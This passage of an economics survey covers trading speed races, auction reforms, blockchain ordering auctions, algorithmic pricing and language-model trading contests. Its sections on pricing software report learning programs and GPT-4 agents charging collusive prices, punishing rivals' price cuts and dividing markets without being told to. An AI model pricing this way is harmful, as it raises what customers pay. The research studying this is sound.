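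Speed still matters for news that breaks just before an auction closes. If a fast firm is ahead of a slow one by *δ* and the auctions are *τ* apart, the lead matters for a fraction *δ*/*τ* of the news. With a lead of 100 microseconds and an auction every 100 milliseconds, that is one piece of news in a thousand, whereas in a continuous market the lead matters for every piece.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) argues against frequent batch auctions. Traders in an auction cannot see firm prices beforehand, and they do not know until it ends whether they have traded. This makes it harder to keep the prices of related assets in line, since a firm that bids for an index fund in New York does not yet know whether to sell futures in Chicago. Although Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, the problem it describes is real.

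### Delays and lotteries

A milder reform keeps continuous trading but slows it down. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through a 38-mile coil of fibre. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, say the delay mainly protects standing orders when prices are volatile.

IEX's delay works because the exchange's own computers receive other exchanges' prices without the delay, so they can reprice certain customers' orders before a sniper's order gets through. Delaying every message equally would not change who wins a race. IEX also uses a formula to predict when a price is about to change, based on how many exchanges still show the best price and how many have just dropped it. If a bid has disappeared from most of them, IEX can lower a customer's bid before the sniper's order arrives.

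The exchange acts quickly and makes forecasts on the customer's behalf, so the customer is protected without doing either. The delay removes the reward for reacting quickly, but a trader who can predict a price change several milliseconds ahead can still profit.

Other exchanges have delayed only the orders that trade against standing quotes. TSX Alpha in Toronto introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015, but exempted market makers' larger standing orders. The delay gives a market maker time to cancel an outdated quote before a sniper can trade against it, but also time to back away from an ordinary investor. If a fund buys on several exchanges at once, the market maker can see the first trades elsewhere and withdraw its offer on the slow exchange. It must be quick to do this, so the rule still rewards speed, but in market makers rather than snipers.

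Some currency platforms instead use chance to reduce the advantage of speed. ParFX holds each order for a random 20 to 80 milliseconds, while EBS has grouped orders arriving within a few milliseconds of one another and released them in random order. Under ParFX's delays, a trader one millisecond ahead of a single rival would win only about 52% of the time. But randomization also gives traders a reason to send duplicate orders. A trader who could send three copies of an order against a rival's one would win 75% of the time with no lead, so a platform also has to limit copies.

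### Taiwan runs the test in reverse

Until 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large stock market that relied mainly on batch auctions, which it held every five seconds. It switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, after nearly ten years of study according to The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's own publication. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected more efficient trading and wanted to give traders information before a trade as well as after it.

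*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones. It splits the cost of a trade into the price impact, which is how far the price moves against the market maker in the next 15 seconds, and a remainder that covers the market maker's other costs and profit. The figures below are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the price.

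| | With auctions | With continuous trading | Change after comparison with Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Other costs and profit | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Total cost to the investor | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

Market makers lost more to traders who were faster or better informed, as Budish and colleagues' model of the speed race predicts. The increase in losses was largest in frequently traded stocks. In the least traded stocks, lower costs elsewhere offset it. Trading volume rose, but prices did not clearly become more accurate, since some measures improved, some got worse and others did not change.

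This is the best evidence from a stock market that continuous trading itself makes speed more valuable, but it is not conclusive. The pandemic was disrupting markets at the time, and Indriawan and colleagues had to infer the auction market's spreads from unfilled orders and could not see who was trading. Taiwan also taxes share sales at 30 basis points, which should make many small arbitrage trades unprofitable, so sniping may not account for the whole increase.

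Citadel Securities reached the opposite conclusion by comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong. It found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, and it estimated that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. However, it estimated spreads from how much prices moved over two minutes, and those movements depend on many things besides spreads. It also subtracted Hong Kong's 80% growth in volume from Taiwan's 95% and attributed the 15% difference to the switch, but Taiwan's volume grew by only about 8% relative to Hong Kong's. The comparison with matched Korean stocks is more convincing on costs. But Indriawan and colleagues counted only the shares on offer at the best prices, so Citadel Securities may be right that more were available at prices further away.

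### The exchange's share of the race

An exchange has reason to prefer continuous trading because it earns more revenue when there is more trading and can also sell speed. US stock exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn only about $0.0001 per share from each side of a trade, according to Budish. They also collect more than $1 billion a year for co-location, fast data and other speed technology.

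In a model that Budish developed with Robin Lee and John Shim, the first exchange to introduce batch auctions would attract traders and make money. But its rivals could copy it, and competition would then push trading fees to zero and leave none of the exchanges with speed to sell. Each exchange can foresee this, so all of them may keep the existing system. Budish thinks a modest push from regulators might be enough to get one exchange to make the switch.

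Almost no market has changed its rules on speed. Indriawan and colleagues mention one US operator, Cboe, which won approval in 2021 to hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Exchanges chose the rules and profit from the race for speed, so the spread of continuous markets is weak evidence that they are better for investors.

### Paying to go first

Blockchains, which are shared public records of transactions, let traders buy their place in the queue. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, about one every 12 seconds. Pending transactions were typically visible to the public, and those with higher fees usually went first. Bots could read other people's orders and pay to get ahead of them.

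The crudest method was copying. If somebody had found a pair of trades that together made $500, a bot could submit the same trades from its own account with a higher fee. It could first simulate the trades on its own computer and check whether it ended up with more money, so it needed no analysis of why they were profitable. Like Kaplan's program in the Santa Fe tournament, the bot relied on others to do the difficult work before it traded.

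Bots can also trade both before and after a customer's order. Many blockchain exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and a customer is about to spend $10,000, which would buy 90.9 tokens.

1. The bot pays to go first and spends $5,000 on 47.6 tokens, which raises the price.
2. The customer's $10,000 now buys only 82.8 tokens and raises the price further.
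3. The bot sells its 47.6 tokens for $5,971, a profit of $971 before fees.

This "sandwich" requires very little forecasting because the bot can see the customer's order before it executes, but other bots can see it too. In 2019 Philip Daian and colleagues documented bidding wars in which arbitrage bots raised their fees to get ahead of one another. Capponi and Zhu note that Daian's team compared this pattern to high-frequency trading.

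Ethereum's traders later moved much of this bidding into sealed auctions. A company called Flashbots let them bid privately to have a group of transactions included. Specialised firms called block builders now assemble whole blocks and bid for the right to add the next one (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, *TimeBoost*, 2025).

A builder can win by arranging transactions better than its rivals or by receiving orders they never see. If the public orders are worth $1,000 to every builder, one that also has private orders worth $200 can bid $1,100 and still make $100. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* (Öz, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) notes that Ethereum's builder market has become more concentrated. This is consistent with access to orders deciding the winner, but it could have other causes.

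### A head start for sale on Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. It keeps pending transactions private, which prevents copying and sandwich attacks. It used to process transactions in order of arrival, but random delays on the way to its server made expensive cables less useful. Traders therefore sent many copies of a transaction so that one might arrive early, and paid a fee for each copy that failed.

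In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a 200-millisecond head start over all other traders, one minute at a time. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and bidding closes 15 seconds before the minute begins.

Capponi and Zhu found that duplicate transactions fell and Arbitrum's revenue rose, compared with similar networks. Traders had shifted some of their spending from racing to bidding, as the designers intended. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) is much more critical, finding that about 30% of the transactions sent with the head start still failed. The failure rate across the whole network fell slightly, from 13.8% to 12.6%, which is consistent with fewer duplicates overall.

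In the first year, two trading firms (Wintermute and Selini Capital) and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74% of the auctions. The trading firms used the head start mainly to exploit price differences between Arbitrum and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges, the same sort of trade as between Chicago and New York.

To bid well, a firm must predict its profit for a minute that has not started. Mamageishvili and colleagues tested this with data from August 2025. For individual minutes, the correlation between winning bids and estimated profits from successful trades was only 0.32 for Wintermute and 0.26 for Selini. Over half-hour periods, it rose above 0.8. The firms could tell when a busy period was under way but not which minutes would be profitable, and they seem to have relied partly on profits from the previous minute.

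This adaptation involves some forecasting but not much strategic depth. Better forecasts may not have been possible, since minute-by-minute profits depend on sudden price changes. The auction still gave firms a reason to study what each minute was worth, which a simple queue would not have done. In August, Wintermute paid $342,000 for minutes in which its trades made an estimated $578,000.

Capital mattered too. One trader wrote on Arbitrum's forum that competing with Wintermute was impossible because Wintermute could trade far more money in a single minute. That minute would have been worth less to the smaller trader even with a perfect forecast.

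In February 2026 the winners, Wintermute and Selini, began to buy the same access more cheaply through Kairos, which wins the minute at auction and resells it one transaction at a time. They still took part in most auctions but bid much less. Arbitrum's average share of the top bid fell from about 63% to about 15%, according to Öz and colleagues.

If resale had led to better use of the head start, the traders' total profits should have grown. Those profits stayed about the same, so Öz and colleagues conclude that weaker competition was the main cause. The two firms kept more of the money without becoming faster or better at valuation. This took some understanding of the auction, probably on the part of their staff rather than their programs.

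### When every transaction carries a bid

Base, a network similar to Arbitrum, sells priority for individual transactions. It collects transactions for a short period and generally puts those with the highest fees first. In July 2025 it replaced each two-second auction with ten 200-millisecond auctions. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) used the change to study 3,032 arbitrage bot accounts.

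The fees these bots paid fell by 59% relative to other busy accounts, partly because prices have less time to drift apart. The profit from correcting a pool's price grows with the square of the price movement, and movements grow with the square root of time, so cutting the interval to a tenth cuts this profit to a tenth, except where a price jumps suddenly. The 59% may be somewhat too high, because Anchuri and colleagues selected bots partly for their high bids, and unusually high bids tend to come down anyway.

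Speed decided few of the observable contests. In August 2025, a bot that outbid the winner seems to have lost because it arrived late in at most 6.6% of contested opportunities, or 2.7% weighted by value. But in the London share races, arrival time decided nearly everything. Changing the rule from first come to highest bid therefore seems to remove most of the reward for speed.

Two things weaken that conclusion. A bot that is too slow may not bother to compete, and then it would not appear in the data. Also, 78% of opportunities attracted only one of the bots studied, so usually neither speed nor bidding decided who won. The lone bot may have been better at finding opportunities, in which case the market rewarded research, or its rivals may have given up. All three researchers also work for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum and had proposed a similar auction.

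Auctions for priority also differ from Budish's batch auctions in who gets the money. When bots compete for an out-of-date offer at $1.53, a batch auction raises the price the seller receives. In an auction for priority, the seller still gets $1.53 and the network collects the bids.

Arbitrum's token holders voted in September 2026 to replace Timeboost with a system like Base's. In *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions (PGA)*, Offchain Labs (2026) proposed rounds of 125 milliseconds, with arrival time used only to break ties. The company may switch the system on after testing, and may change the length of the rounds to between 25 and 250 milliseconds.

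That setting will determine how much speed is worth. A 30-millisecond lead puts a bot in an earlier round than its rival 12% of the time if rounds last 250 milliseconds, and every time if they last 25 milliseconds. The same vote covered a new "Fast Feed" of data, which would send 97% of its revenue to Arbitrum's treasury, according to NewsBTC's *Arbitrum Fast Feed Proposal Would Route 97% Of Revenue To DAO Treasury* (2026). Arbitrum, like the stock exchanges, would then have income that depends on traders wanting data sooner.

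## Pricing software and learning algorithms that keep prices high

Bots on an exchange compete for trades that are over in an instant, but shops that sell the same products post prices day after day and can see each other's prices. A shop that cuts its price wins extra customers only until its rivals respond. If software makes those responses fast and automatic, price cuts might become pointless rather than more common.

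### Five sellers of allergy drugs

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly prices from April 2018 to October 2019 for seven brands of allergy drugs at five large US online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart. The retailers appear only as A to E.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Average price compared with A's for the same product |
|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – |
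| B | At any hour, but less often | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The faster a retailer could change its prices, the less it charged. The two fastest, A and B, also responded to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than it otherwise would have, and B 34% more often. The faster retailers had leads of hours or days, far longer than those on the exchanges.

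Five retailers are too few to prove that speed caused the low prices. Brown and MacKay estimated shipping costs by comparing packs of different sizes, and found that these costs explained little of the price gap. But retailers D and E may have had more loyal customers.

### How a cheaper rival can raise prices

Brown and MacKay's model shows why a fast seller who undercuts everyone may not be good for customers. In a scaled-up version of their example, two sellers have no costs. Each sells 100 units, minus 10 for every dollar of its own price, plus 10 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each charges $10 and makes $1,000, and neither can gain by changing its price alone.

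Now suppose one seller gets software that immediately responds to any price its rival sets with the seller's most profitable price, which is halfway between $10 and the rival's price.

1. The slow seller considers charging a dollar more. That used to cost it 10 sales, but now the fast seller will also go up by 50 cents, so it loses only 5.
2. It therefore raises its price, and does best at $15. It sells 75 units and makes $1,125.
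3. The software answers with $12.50. The fast seller sells 125 units and makes $1,562.50.

Both sellers make more money and all their customers pay more, even though the sellers have no agreement. The fast seller charges the lower price, which matches the data.

On the exchanges, a firm had to match its rivals' speed or lose the races. Here, the slow seller is better off staying slow, because if both sellers could change their prices equally often, they would return to $10 and $1,000. Fast and slow sellers can therefore coexist. The slow seller has to think ahead, while the fast seller follows a rule that takes one line of arithmetic.

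If both sellers commit to automatic rules, prices can rise even further. Suppose each charges $10 plus a third of the other's price. Both end up charging $15 and make $1,500, the most they could earn as a cartel. Neither can gain by changing its rule, even though neither rule depends on past prices or includes a threat. Other pairs of rules lead to other prices, including low ones. Brown and MacKay expect high prices partly because simulated sellers who experimented with their rules tended to reach them.

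Rules like these can also go badly wrong. In 2011, one bookseller on Amazon priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round raised the price by about 27%, until it reached nearly $24 million.

For the allergy drugs, Brown and MacKay estimate that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5% and profits by about 10%. Retailer A's profit rose most, by 22%. These estimates come from a model fitted to the prices, with Google searches used as a proxy for sales, so they are much less certain than the price gaps.

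### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record showed which ones had bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, how strongly it responded to the oil price, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its biggest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

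Stations that were already becoming more profitable might have been keener to buy the software. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues relied on how many of a brand's stations had adopted it, since a brand's head office may encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to any one station's local market. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report in a shorter article that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no such increase.

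In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. This pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the increase. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, which would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11. In an earlier version, Assad and colleagues found an increase of 28% where both of two local stations adopted, and no change where only one did.

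The lack of benefit to lone adopters is good evidence that the software weakened competition, because a tool that only predicted demand better should have helped them too. The result fits a market where both sellers respond quickly, rather than the model of one fast seller and one slow one, in which a single adopter is enough to raise prices. After every station in an area had adopted the software, each became no more likely to follow a rival's price increase but more likely to match a cut at once, and a station that expects an immediate match has little to gain from cutting its price.

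The programs may have learned to do this or followed a rule to match price cuts, and it is impossible to tell which from the prices alone. The software companies advertise machine learning but reveal little about how their products work.

### A program that learns to punish

Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can inspect the programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation. In their main experiment, a situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had last charged. Each seller had 15 possible prices, so each program's table covered 225 situations and held 3,375 estimates.

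The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. It then updates the estimate for that price:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just made + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

Here *δ* is the weight the program gives to the future. The program makes random choices less often over time. It has no model of its rival or its customers, and nobody tells it to cooperate.

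Pairs of these programs learned to charge high prices. On a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is monopoly profit, they averaged 85%. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out why the programs didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price once. The other then cut its price too. Both gradually raised their prices, usually returning to their original levels after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it.

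Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, so that they couldn't punish price cuts, prices stayed close to the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also charged much less. These results are strong evidence that punishment, not a failure to learn, kept prices high.

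The programs had some strategic depth, since they gave up a quick gain for later profit. But the researchers gave them that long horizon by setting *δ*, and the finished program only looks up its next price in a table.

### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. If a period lasts five minutes, that is about eight years, longer than most shops would let a program experiment.

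Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that a firm could first train its program in a simulation, which takes seconds of computing time. But a program trained with one partner learns to cooperate only with that partner. When the researchers paired programs that had not trained together, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, which would still be months for a shop. The delay would matter much less in financial markets, where millions of interactions can take place within days.

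The results were also weaker when another seller entered and left the market at random. The profit measure fell below 60%, and price cuts paid off in a sizeable fraction of cases. Calvano and colleagues did not test their programs under lasting changes in one seller's costs. Such changes would make it hard for the other seller's program to distinguish a price cut justified by lower costs from an attempt to take its sales.

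How a program explores seems to matter too. In a 2021 paper, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the design of the learning method could determine how high prices went. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that the programs in that paper explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. This defends their original result, but also means that a programmer's fairly technical choice can determine whether high prices depend on punishment.

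### Profit from a shared mistake

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which the traders are learning programs with private information about what an asset is worth. A large order moves the price and reveals some of that information, so the informed traders earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. But each has an incentive to trade more than the others.

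The programs learned to hold back anyway, in one of two ways. Where prices showed fairly clearly what rivals were doing, the programs learned to punish rivals. They traded cautiously until a price move suggested that a rival had traded too much, and then traded aggressively themselves.

Where prices were noisier, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose two traders choose between small and large orders:

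| | Rival places a small order | Rival places a large order |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | $10 | $5 |
| Large order | $12 on average | $7 on average |

A large order always pays better, so two competent traders would both place large orders and make $7. But random price movements affect a large order more. For example, a large order against a small one is equally likely to make $2 or $22.

Suppose a program tries a large order against a rival that keeps to small ones, and makes $2. It then rates large orders below small ones, which make a steady $10, and goes back to small orders. It won't correct this mistake unless it tries large orders again. If the first large order makes $22 instead, the program continues with large orders, and each new result tests its estimate. If each result counts for half of the estimate, two bad results in a row will always bring it below $10, and the program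 will stop placing large orders. If both programs wrongly give up on large orders, each earns $10 instead of $7.

High profits therefore need not be a sign of strategic depth. Two programs that had learned to punish each other would look the same in the accounts as two that had given up on large orders by accident. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs chose how much to produce. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future had no way to punish anyone, yet they held back production even more than far-sighted programs did.

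Selection might not remove the flaw quickly, either. A trader without it would place large orders and make $12 against the others' $5. But as long as every firm uses similar software, the owners see good profits and have little reason to look for a problem. Firms can share errors in other ways too. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds that competition can weaken when firms' models make similar predictions about the same customers, even if the firms never communicate.

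Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues themselves write that there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair and matters in law, but the traders' extra profit is the same under any name. A bigger limitation is that these results come from a simulation, which shows what learning programs could do but isn't evidence that trading firms' programs behave this way.

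### Language models that set prices

A language model is already trained on a great deal of text about business, so it may not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The models had access to past prices and profits and could record notes for use in later periods. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 periods, they were charging well above the competitive price.

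This largely answers the objection about training time, but the results depended on the wording of the instructions. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually sells more units. The models' written plans often included avoiding price wars as a goal, and Fish and colleagues found that this concern contributed to the high prices.

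A seller that avoids a price cut because it predicts a price war is taking its rivals' next move into account, which requires more strategic depth than looking up a price in a table. But a model may instead have applied the general advice that price wars are bad for business, without predicting what this particular rival would do. The sensitivity to wording fits that explanation. The experiment also involved no selection, since nobody replaced the sellers that earned less.

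Language models can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that could each produce several goods. The firms had memory but could not communicate directly, and they came to specialise in different goods. The same review mentions work in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

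### A fast rule against a learner

Brown and MacKay (2025) show in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* that a rival can exploit a pricing program that is still learning by pushing it to charge more. Calvano and colleagues had left open the possibility that a rival might break up these high prices by exploiting such a program.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* uses the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. In the earlier market with two sellers, suppose the fast one always charges $2.50 less than the slow one. The slow seller then sells 75 units whatever it charges. If it learns by trying slightly different prices and watching its profit, it will find that every increase raises its profit, and it will keep raising its price until some customers stop buying. That happens at $16.25, given the limits on what customers will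 pay in Brown and MacKay's original example. The fast seller then charges $13.75 and makes about $1,719, more than the $1,500 it would get from an equal cartel, while the slow seller makes about $1,219.

The learner needs no information about whether it has a rival. In simulations, Brown and MacKay found that prices moved quickly to this kind of outcome, and that customers could end up worse off than under a full cartel. But the fast seller must stick to its rule even when a different price would earn more that day. Software makes this easier, since firms change their pricing rules much less often than their prices.

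The result also holds when the rival looks ahead, so more strategic depth would not necessarily protect it. Matching the fast seller's speed would help more, because the pressure comes from the fast seller's threat to undercut the rival's price before the rival can respond. Whether a seller can match that speed may depend on the platform where it trades. According to Brown and MacKay, a platform that puts its sellers' profits first has a reason to let some of them reprice faster than others.

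## Language-model agents as traders and shoppers

Most of the programs that learned to keep prices high in simulations looked up their next price in a table. A language model can write out pages of reasoning before each decision, so it seems more likely to show strategic depth. Since October 2025, several organisations have let language models trade real money without human help, and most of the models have lost money.

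### Alpha Arena

Nof1, an American AI lab, started the Alpha Arena contest on 18 October 2025. It gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for 17 days, with leverage of up to 20 times. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six received the same instructions and market data, but no news. Every two or three minutes, each model had to choose whether to buy, sell short, hold or close a position. At that pace, the quality of a decision should matter more than its speed, so slow reactions are unlikely to explain the results.

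In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,000 in its account and bought $67,000 worth of bitcoin at $108,026 a coin. It planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell, in which case it would have lost a tenth of its money. Over almost 16 hours, the model reviewed the position 443 times and decided to hold each time. The position closed automatically when the price reached $111,000, so a fixed rule would have done the same as the model after the purchase.

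The results in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* agree on the winners but not on the losers.

| Model | Return according to Sina | Return according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
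| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

The winner made 43 trades, while Gemini made 238. In Nof1's early test runs, the models traded so often for such small gains that fees dominated their results. Nof1 then changed the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades.

The next contest, season 1.5, began in November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that followed the prices of US technology shares, with $10,000 each in four separate competitions. One competition had no special conditions, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one allowed more leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that all 32 together lost about a third of their money.

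Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 35% in the competition where models could see their rivals' results. This gain may have come from trading less rather than from modelling opponents. Grok made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Qwen had been the patient trader in the first season, so even a model's trading style may not carry over from one market to another.

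### What a short contest can show

The six models in the first season lost an average of 28%, according to Sina's figures. Their returns varied so much that a rough 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −64% to +8%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models' returns were independent, but all six traded the same six coins over the same 17 days.

Qwen's victory could easily have been luck. If all six models were equally bad, with the same average and spread of returns, the best would still be expected to finish at about +16%. By Farmer's formula for telling skill from luck, a trader needs a yearly Sharpe ratio above 9 to demonstrate skill in 17 days. The contest also had no benchmark for buying and holding bitcoin, so its results do not show whether Qwen beat that simple strategy.

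A longer contest gives firmer evidence of losses. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as tomorrow's temperature. The models could search the web before trading but could not borrow. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%. The average loss was 24%, with a rough confidence interval from 18% to 30%. This interval is also too narrow, because most of the bets the models held to the end were on the weather.

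Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 25 days but down 20% by day 57. A 25-day contest, longer than either season of Alpha Arena, would have ended with a profitable winner.

The choice of market mattered too. The same six models also traded on another exchange, Polymarket, for the last four weeks and lost an average of only 1.1%, though one of them avoided a loss by making no trades. On Polymarket they could look for bets themselves instead of choosing from a fixed list. They may have chosen better, or Polymarket's prices may have been more favourable.

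In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues ran ten models in live currency markets for six weeks. Qwen was again among the leaders, but DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena's first season, lost heavily. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests and found that the median model made a profit in only two. Every contest had at least one profitable model, as one would expect if many of the winners were lucky.

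The models in these contests are several months to a year old, and newer ones may trade better. By late November 2026, Nof1 had not begun its second full season, which is due to allow web searches and longer reasoning. Successful traders may also be missing from the public record. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, wrote on his blog that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

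### Losing to simple rules

Keeping the $10,000 in cash would have beaten four of the six models in Alpha Arena's first season, 26 of the 32 accounts in season 1.5 and all six models on Kalshi. Cash compares well when prices fall, so buying and holding is a fairer benchmark. *StockBench* (2025) gave models daily prices, company figures and news over several months and found most struggled to beat buying and holding shares. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes this as the consistent finding in the literature.

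*When Agents Trade* (2025), however, found that language-model agents often beat buying and holding in live trading. But returns varied widely with the choice of model. One agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% with GPT-4.1 to +22% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With so many combinations of agent, model and share, some could beat the market by chance.

Trading costs are another reason for caution about reported profits. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies of trading agents documented them explicitly. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) included fees in simulations using past market data. Careless trading could lose money to fees and bad bets, while a simple rule that took fees into account could remain competitive in volatile markets. The test used a small language model, so it is weak evidence about the best models.

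The largest record comes from a company that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two groups of agents. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded very speculative cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an account that swapped its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it even if prices never moved. About 16% of the accounts made a profit.

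The second group had more than 500 agents and traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. By late July they had lost a combined $217,000, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for small traders on the same exchange. Those small traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders.

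The agents often found a profitable position but failed to keep the profit. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but about half of these still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues estimate that a fixed rule to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 0.39% per position. The rule would not have made the group profitable, because the agents' choice of trades was no better than chance.

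Agents' rankings in one period were almost unrelated to their rankings in the next (correlation 0.018), so an investor who gave more money to the winners would have been rewarding luck. Among the high-frequency firms in Sweden, by contrast, much of a firm's advantage in a good month carried over into the next.

### When longer reasoning pays

Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena's first season and was the only model that did not run at its highest reasoning setting. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between how much text a model processed per decision and how well it traded on Kalshi. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models differed in many other ways.

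*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, showed models the front pages of 15 past newspapers, with any mention of market moves removed, and let them bet on shares and bonds as if trading one day before publication. Each model started with $1 million and played ten times. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5's average final wealth rose from $1.5 million to $2.8 million, and its daily Sharpe ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.34.

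This is the best evidence in these tests that reasoning can help when there is no hurry. But all ten games used the same 15 days, so the improvement could be chance, and a model might remember what markets did on a famous day. Gemini's stronger version also predicted better than its basic one, yet lost almost half its money because it bet too much. When Elm Wealth told that version to read the firm's book on how much to bet, it made a profit of 30% with predictions about as good as before.

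Barton and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action. In 45% of decisions to open a position, their agents stated how far the price could move before they lost it. Those that did so bet just as much as the others and had their positions forcibly closed more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%.

Reasoning also costs money. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading decisions with three models and found no measurable difference in quality. Claude Fable 5 gave more consistent answers than the two Qwen models, but it cost about 49 cents per decision, while the cheaper Qwen cost 2 cents. At one decision every 15 minutes, Claude would cost $47 a day, so a $10,000 account would have to earn 0.47% daily to cover the reasoning.

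The same $47 would be negligible for a $10 million account. Expensive reasoning therefore suits large traders better, as long as it improves their decisions and their trades do not move the price too far. The replay used fixed past situations, so it does not rule out a better model earning more over months of live trading.

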